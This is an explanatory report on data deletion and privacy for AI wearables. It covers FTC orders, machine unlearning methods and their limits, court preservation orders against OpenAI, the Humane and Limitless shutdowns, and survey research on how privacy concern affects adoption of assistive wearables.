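The FTC argued that children's recordings were valuable to Amazon because children speak differently from adults, and the recordings helped train Alexa to understand children. But the terms the FTC announced don't require Amazon to delete the models it had already trained.

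Other FTC orders went further. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had kept photos after users deactivated their accounts. In 2021, the FTC required it to delete those photos, the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, the diet company WW had to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without parental permission.

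Deleting the model takes away the benefit of using the data unlawfully, and regulators can enforce it without working out what each photo contributed. But it's a poor way to handle an ordinary deletion request. If one of a million wearers deletes a recording, destroying the whole model would also discard what it learned from everyone else.

### Retraining with shards

Training slightly adjusts a model's weights for each batch of examples, and every adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so the company can't simply subtract one recording's effect from the trained model. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data without fully retraining the model.

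*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to make exact removal take less computation. The company divides its data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. To remove a recording, the company retrains only the model that used it.

With a million recordings in 20 equal shards, each model trains on 50,000. A single deletion then requires retraining on the other 49,999 recordings in that shard, which is one twentieth of the data. Further requests soon reach other shards. If *k* deletions fall at random, the average number of shards affected is:

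20 × (1 − (19/20)^*k*)

| Random deletions | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

It takes about 72 random deletions, on average, to affect every shard. A single wearer who deletes a few hundred recordings could do this if the company has scattered them across the shards. Keeping all of a wearer's recordings in one shard limits the work to one twentieth again.

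The company can also collect deletion requests and process them in batches. Processing 72 deletions one by one takes as much computation as 3.6 complete trainings, while processing them together takes at most one. But the deleted recordings continue to influence the model until the next batch is processed.

Bourtoule and colleagues also saved the model's state several times during training, so that deleting a recording required retraining only from the last state saved before that recording was used. Their method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photos of house numbers. On a much harder image task, it was only 1.36 times as fast.

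Each model learns from far less data, which can reduce accuracy. This might be acceptable for a wake-word detector but much less so for a large language model, because 20 models each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably be worse than one trained on all of it.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished model. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the deleted examples, which makes the model less likely to reproduce them but can also damage unrelated abilities. Gradient difference limits this damage by adding ordinary training on data the company wants to keep. Representation misdirection scrambles the model's internal signals when the input concerns a chosen subject. Researchers have used it mainly to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, rather than one person's data.

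These methods need much less computing than retraining, but a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) by compressing language models after unlearning. Models treated with methods that also protect general performance retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the team stored each weight in only four bits.

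Compressing a model to four bits can undo unlearning, because unlearning changes many weights only slightly. Four bits allow just 16 values, so rounding can give a weight the same value it would have had without unlearning. Wearables are particularly exposed because developers compress models this way to fit them onto phones and glasses.

Further training can also bring information back. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, undid leading unlearning methods with at most 16 steps of additional training. To test whether such training merely teaches the model the facts again, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88%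 of their accuracy before unlearning, so most of the information had still been in the weights.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising approach. The researchers trained a partly reset copy of the model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one, so that it learned the remaining behaviour without inheriting all the old weights. The resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one trained without the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% as much computation. That is still far too much to repeat for every deletion request.

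Most of these tests concern facts or subjects that appear many times in the training data. A single voice recording may affect a model much less. The attacks also require access to the model's weights, so they matter more for a model that runs on a phone than for one that stays on a company's server.

Even retraining a model from scratch without a deleted recording can expose that recording if someone kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025), Wu, Pang and colleagues compared language models from before and after this kind of retraining, known as exact unlearning, and used the differences to extract the removed text. In some cases, this doubled the success rate. Companies therefore need to delete old model versions too, but they can't recall a version that outsiders have already downloaded.

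The easiest protection is to delay training. If a company waited 30 days before using new recordings, anything a wearer deleted in that time would never reach the model.

### When a court stops deletion

On 13 May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and the judge wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence (MLex, *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets*, 2025). The order even covered temporary chats (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, 2025).

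It applied to the free version, most paid subscriptions, and many business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their requests. A protected server that keeps nothing after answering should offer similar protection.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving output for accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved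 data, and that nobody else would receive it "at this time".

The publishers separately asked for a sample of conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that a court upheld an order to produce 20 million de-identified chats, out of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, under access controls meant to limit copying and printing.

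In March 2026, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The judge told the two sides to agree on a method for de-identifying these logs as well, in an order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

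US courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve relevant electronic evidence, so the lawsuits over accidental recordings by Meta's glasses may require Meta to keep some of the recordings that wearers most want deleted.

### When the company closes or changes hands

In February 2025, Humane announced that it was discontinuing its clip-on assistant, the AI Pin, as part of a deal with HP. Engadget reported that owners had ten days' notice before the pins lost nearly all their functions. Humane told them to download their data because it would permanently wipe "all remaining customer data" when it switched off the servers on 28 February, according to Fortune (2025). Biometric Update's *Humane is bricking AI Pins following $116M HP buyout* quotes a similar promise covering all personal information on Humane's servers. Owners had no practical way to check whether Humane kept this promise.

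Limitless, the maker of a recording pendant, by contrast kept its service open to existing customers when Meta bought it in December 2025. Siroker (2025), in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, told them that the service would continue through 2026, without a subscription fee, if they accepted a new privacy policy and new terms. They could export or delete their data in the app.

Limitless closed its service in the EU, the UK, Brazil, China, Israel, South Korea and Turkey on 5 December. Customers there had until 19 December to download their information, after which the company would permanently delete their accounts. Siroker wrote that the data of customers elsewhere would "remain safe" whether or not they continued to use the pendant, which suggests that the company would keep the data of people who did nothing. He gave no date for deleting it.

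Automatic deletion keeps the conversations of people who miss the announcement from passing to a new owner, but it can destroy years of notes that someone relies on. A longer notice period with deletion at the end would reduce both risks. Neither company's announcement offered anything to the bystanders in the recordings.

### Proof of deletion

A wearer can usually get a message in the app, and perhaps a written confirmation, saying that their data has been deleted. In the EU, they can also ask the company for all the personal data it still holds about them. If the reply includes a transcript they had deleted, the deletion failed. An empty reply is less conclusive, because the company may have searched only its main database or may no longer be able to connect a surviving copy to the account.

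Regulators can demand much more, including deletion logs, backup schedules, contractors' confirmations, records of key destruction and certificates for retired drives. They could also record an invented sentence on an ordinary account, delete it, and have the company search every system for the text and its embedding. This test could reveal the fault alleged in the Alexa case, where a deletion request removed data from one database but not from another.

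Nobody can currently get comparable proof from a trained model's weights. Membership inference tests check whether a model fits a deleted recording better than similar recordings it was never trained on. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed that training with or without a particular example can produce the same weights. They concluded that a company can prove unlearning only by letting an auditor examine the procedure it used, which means the company must keep records of what went into each version of the model.

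## How privacy concerns affect the use of assistive wearables

Privacy concerns make people somewhat less willing to use wearables, but the device's usefulness matters more. In a large meta-analysis of health technology, intention to use was about twice as strongly linked to usefulness as to privacy risk. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, which can't show who buys a device or keeps wearing it. Relatives or employers may also decide for the wearer. Sales of Meta's glasses have grown despite a backlash, but sales figures don't count people who decided not to buy.

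### Concern, intention, purchase and continued use

Studies of "acceptance" can measure four different outcomes:

| Outcome | Typical measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated concern | Agreement with "I would be concerned" | Whether the concern changes what people do |
| Intention to use | Agreement with "I am likely to use this" | Whether people follow through |
| Purchase | Units sold, or revenue | Who wears the device, and for how long |
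| Continued use | Activity over weeks or months | Why people stop |

People can worry about the privacy risks of an assistive wearable and still want it, and they may stop using it for an unrelated reason. For example, a blind man might worry that camera glasses will film his letters, but want them because nobody at home can read the letters to him. If a charity buys him a pair, he might give them up after a month because the battery runs out by lunchtime.

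People's intention to use health apps and wearables predicts their actual use only moderately well. *Getting Connected to M-Health Technologies through a Meta-Analysis* (Calegari, Tortorella and Fettermann, 2023) combined ten studies that measured both and found a correlation of 0.49, which means intention accounts for about a quarter of the variation in use.

### How acceptance models estimate the effect

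Many researchers use the technology acceptance model, which assumes that people form an attitude to a device based on how useful and easy to use it seems, and that this attitude shapes their intention to use it. To study privacy, researchers add a score for concern and fit equations such as these:

attitude = *a*₁ × usefulness + *a*₂ × concern + error

intention = *b*₁ × usefulness + *b*₂ × attitude + *b*₃ × concern + error

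The coefficients are in standard deviations, so an *a*₂ of −0.16 means that, other things being equal, people who are one standard deviation more worried have an attitude score 0.16 standard deviations lower. Concern can affect intention directly (*b*₃) or through attitude (*a*₂ × *b*₂).

*Cultural Differences in the Use of Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (2025) applies this model to surveys of 402 Americans and 898 South Koreans. Concern had no significant direct effect on intention in either country. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published coefficients.

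| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Average concern, from 1 to 7 | 5.58 | 6.17 |
| Effect of concern on attitude | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Effect of attitude on intention | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Effect of concern on intention, through attitude | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Effect of usefulness on intention, direct and through attitude | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Within each country, people who were more worried about privacy were slightly less willing to use the glasses. The Koreans were on average both more worried and more willing, so comparing only the national averages could suggest that worry encourages use.

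The survey measured concern by asking people how they would feel if a stranger recorded them, and intention by asking whether they would record and share things themselves. It therefore tested whether people who dislike being filmed are less keen to film. It didn't ask wearers about a company storing their own data, so the results don't cover that concern.

Rauschnabel, He and Ro (2018) found in *Antecedents to the adoption of augmented reality smart glasses* that a threat to other people's privacy could strongly influence the decision to use smart glasses, while a threat to the wearer's own privacy did not.

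These models also can't prove cause and effect when people answer all the questions at once. Someone who already wants the glasses may play down the risks.

### How large the effect is

Calegari and colleagues' full analysis covers 84 articles and 31,609 respondents. These are some of the average correlations with intention to use:

| Factor | Studies | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 77 | 0.34 |
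| Influence of other people | 57 | 0.28 |
| Ease of use | 67 | 0.23 |
| Privacy risk | 8 | −0.16 |

If half of a group is more worried than the other half, and half of the whole group intends to use a device, a correlation of −0.16 would mean that 42% of the more worried half intend to use it, compared with 58% of the less worried half. The same calculation for usefulness gives 67% of those who find the device more useful and 33% of those who find it less useful.

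The privacy estimate comes from only eight studies with 3,519 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.26 to −0.07. Results differed between studies, and one found a positive relationship. Calegari and colleagues think the effect of privacy risk has grown over the years, but their trend coefficient is positive, which for a negative relationship would normally mean the effect has weakened.

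Research on what people share online shows more clearly how privacy concern relates to behaviour. In 2020, Yu and colleagues concluded from a meta-analysis that concern had no significant effect on disclosure, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. In *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (2021), Dienlin and Sun dispute this, pointing out that Yu's team tested only the direct effect of concern and ignored its effect through intention. The overall correlation between concern and disclosure was −0.06, which is tiny but statistically significant. For perceived risk, it was −0.165. Most of the underlying studies relied on self-reported behaviour.

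*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh et al., 2017) combined 166 studies of 75,269 people. People with more privacy concerns were less likely to use online services and more likely to protect themselves, though concern didn't predict the use of social networks. Results were similar whether intentions or behaviour were measured, except for information sharing. Surveys of intention are therefore informative but don't replace records of use.

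How researchers word their questions may explain many of the disagreements. Peng et al. cite an analysis by Masur (2023) in which the way researchers measured concern accounted for about 55% of the variation in results. Questions about a specific behaviour produced stronger and more consistent effects than questions about privacy in general. Asking people whether they would let smart glasses film their kitchen is therefore likely to predict use better than asking whether they value their privacy.

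### Blind and low-vision users

Blind people use camera assistants to read labels, find objects and describe a room. They usually choose the device themselves, but they may be unable to check what else is in the picture before sending it.

In *"I am uncomfortable sharing what I can't see"* (2020), Akter, Dosono and colleagues surveyed 155 people with visual impairments about services in which a person answers questions about a photo or video. When other people were in the picture, the respondents worried more about those people's privacy than their own. They were more comfortable sharing embarrassing information with family than with friends. The survey didn't measure how many people gave up a service because of these concerns.

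In *VizWiz-Priv* (2019), Gurari, Li and colleagues identified private content in 5,537 images that blind people had taken while using a visual assistance service. Some of them may not have known what the camera had captured, so their use of the service doesn't prove that they accepted the privacy risk.

Refusing to use a camera assistant can also reduce a person's privacy. Someone who can't read a hospital letter may have to show it to a neighbour they meet every day, and might reasonably prefer to send it to a company's server.

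### Older adults and people with dementia

In *User Acceptance of Wrist-Worn Activity Trackers Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, 20 people wore two trackers for 21 days each. The study found a moderate negative correlation (−0.43) between acceptance and responses to the statement "I had no concerns about my privacy". The researchers interpret this as concern reducing acceptance, but unless they reversed the scale, it means that people with fewer concerns accepted the device less. They also suggest that some participants worried little because they didn't understand the risks.

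Other surveys don't measure privacy separately. *The willingness to continue using wearable devices among the elderly* combines it with technical security in a single factor called "perceived reliability", so a link between that factor and continued use could come from either privacy or security.

Relatives often have a say in whether someone uses an assistive wearable, and their priorities can differ from the wearer's. For *Why Older Adults and Their Children Disagree About In-Home Surveillance Technology, Sensors, and Tracking*, Berridge and Wetle (2020) interviewed older parents and their adult children. The children tended to like the technologies more than their parents did, and underestimated how well their parents could understand the technologies.

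People with dementia may be unable to give informed consent to using a wearable, or may forget having given it. In *Attitudes of Family and Professional Care-Givers towards the Use of GPS for Tracking Patients with Dementia*, Landau, Werner and colleagues (2009) surveyed relatives and professional carers, and both groups put the patient's safety ahead of autonomy. However, the carers were judging whether to track someone else, and a location tracker records only its wearer. A camera that helps with memory would film the carers too.

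### Workers with AR guidance

Augmented reality (AR) glasses can show a worker which part to fit or which shelf to go to. The employer usually buys them and decides who wears them, so daily use doesn't show that workers accept the recording. The employer can also use the data that guides a worker to measure their speed and mistakes, and the camera may film colleagues.

In 2015, the logistics company DHL reported on a trial in a Dutch warehouse, where ten staff used smart glasses for three weeks to find and collect items. DHL measured a 25% gain in efficiency. This explains why an employer might want the glasses, but a short company trial is weak evidence of whether workers would have chosen them.

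*Employee acceptance of wearable technology in the workplace* (Jacobs, Hettinger and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,273 employed adults about wearables in general. Acceptance was highest when the purpose was safety. People reported better past experiences when their employer had involved them in choosing the device and told them how it would use the data. These are associations, and employers who consult and inform their staff may also earn their trust in other ways.

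### When bystanders know about a disability

For *The AT Effect* (2016), Profita, Albaghli and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people about someone using a head-mounted display in public, and varied what respondents knew about the user. Respondents rated the use as more acceptable when they knew the device supported a person with a disability.

This tolerance has limits. For *Up to a Limit?* (2018), Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues surveyed 62 sighted people and interviewed nine. Participants were more willing to share some kinds of information about themselves with visually impaired users than with others, and would share more if they had better control over it. Consent still matters to bystanders in general. In the camera-glasses survey by Wang and colleagues, they wanted more opportunity to consent than wearers would offer.

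To benefit from this tolerance, the wearer has to make the disability known. A white cane does this automatically, but someone with memory loss or partial sight would have to explain, perhaps to every stranger on a train. In *In the Shadow of Misperception* (2011), Shinohara and Wobbrock interviewed 20 people about assistive technology and found that some devices marked their users as disabled. Participants also met people who assumed they would be helpless without the device. Ordinary-looking glasses don't mark the wearer as disabled, but a bystander may then suspect the wearer of secret filming. A badge stating the device's assistive purpose would reduce the suspicion but disclose private health information.

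### Everyday use of VisionClaw

The VisionClaw trial recorded what people did with a camera assistant, rather than what they expected to do. Four of its developers used it in daily life in February and March 2026. They made 555 requests on 55 active days, or about ten a day. The developers call the system "always-on", but they used it for 25.8 hours in total, an average of only 28 minutes per active day.

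Looking things up accounted for 30% of requests, shopping for 19%, saving information for 16%, communication for 14%, recalling past events for 12% and controlling devices for 9%. Only 39% of requests involved the camera.

The wearers relied on the assistant for minor tasks but checked important emails and purchases on a screen. The assistant became more useful as it collected more data. One wearer imported years of records from Google, Facebook and other services, and could then ask what had happened on the same day five years earlier. Someone who limited storage for privacy reasons would lose some of that benefit.

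In a separate laboratory test, 12 people completed tasks 13% to 37% faster with VisionClaw than with simpler versions. But they succeeded at only 58% of note-taking tasks with VisionClaw, mainly because it misread small print on receipts. Anyone relying on it to read medicine labels would need much better accuracy.

Liu and colleagues chose four members of their own team as the trial's wearers, partly because continuous recording raised serious privacy concerns. The trial therefore left out the people whom those concerns might have deterred. The wearers had also built the system and understood how it handled their data, so their continued use doesn't show whether ordinary buyers or disabled people would keep using it.

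### Strong sales and a public backlash

Meta sold more than 7 million pairs of its glasses in 2025, according to a figure cited by Orenbach and Wool. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays more than doubled year on year in each half of 2025.

The reports about Sama's reviewers appeared in February 2026, so the 2025 figures can't show how buyers reacted to them. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, said that sales of AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to Digital Journal's *AI glasses help propel EssilorLuxottica sales growth* (2026). The company gave no sales figure. In October, it reported 20% growth in revenue from wearables, but EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) notes that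 this category includes its hearing glasses. The lower growth rate therefore doesn't by itself show that demand for AI glasses slowed.

In July, Bell (2026) reported in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that online criticism was affecting owners' habits. Reuters reports that several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted the glasses. New York announced a ban on recording eyewear in its more than 1,240 courthouses from 20 July, according to Security.org's *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*. Such bans could also affect people who need the glasses to read, unless the venue makes an exception.

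These accounts are compatible with strong sales, because sales figures include people who buy the glasses and then don't use them. About 90% of buyers stopped using Meta's earlier Ray-Ban Stories, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Bizhankook, a Korean business outlet. It is unclear from that figure whether they stopped because of privacy, poor battery life or boredom.

Sales might have grown faster without the backlash, and reports about some owners can't show how many changed their habits. Neither the sales figures nor the reports separate people who rely on the glasses for a disability from those who use them for music and holiday videos. Security.org also found that only about 5% of American adults had adopted smart glasses, so current owners may be less worried about privacy than potential buyers.

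### Whether reassurance increases use

Companies can try to reduce privacy concern with recording lights, local processing, deletion controls or clearer explanations. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* (Luu and Harrison, 2026) combined 305 papers and found that assurances and a sense of control affect concern more than age, gender or personality does. However, lower concern doesn't necessarily lead to more use.

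The evidence on deletion comes closest to measuring whether people would buy a device. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) showed 1,371 people privacy labels for internet-connected devices. People said they were more willing to buy a device if its maker didn't retain or share their data. But some protections made a device seem safer without making people more willing to buy it, partly because they expected the device to be less convenient. The participants didn't spend their own money.

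A recording light can only reassure people who notice it. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested the light beside a laptop's webcam. Fewer than half of the participants noticed it while working on the computer, and only 5% noticed it while working on paper in front of the computer. Bystanders several metres from a pair of smart glasses may be no more likely to notice the light on them.

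Explanations can also lead people to expect more privacy than a system provides. In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) tested descriptions of differential privacy on 2,424 people. People were more willing to share data when they thought a leak was less likely, but the descriptions that companies use gave them inconsistent and sometimes false expectations. For instance, someone might think that a company can't read their data when the company collects the original data and only then adds the noise. "Processed on your device" could mislead in a similar way, because the device may still send the resulting text to a server.

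Giving people more control can increase their exposure. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein ran three experiments in which students answered personal questions. Those who felt more in control of publishing their answers revealed more, even when there was a higher risk that others would see and use the information. If wearers respond similarly, a prominent delete button could encourage them to record more private conversations, even if pressing it leaves the transcripts on the company's servers.
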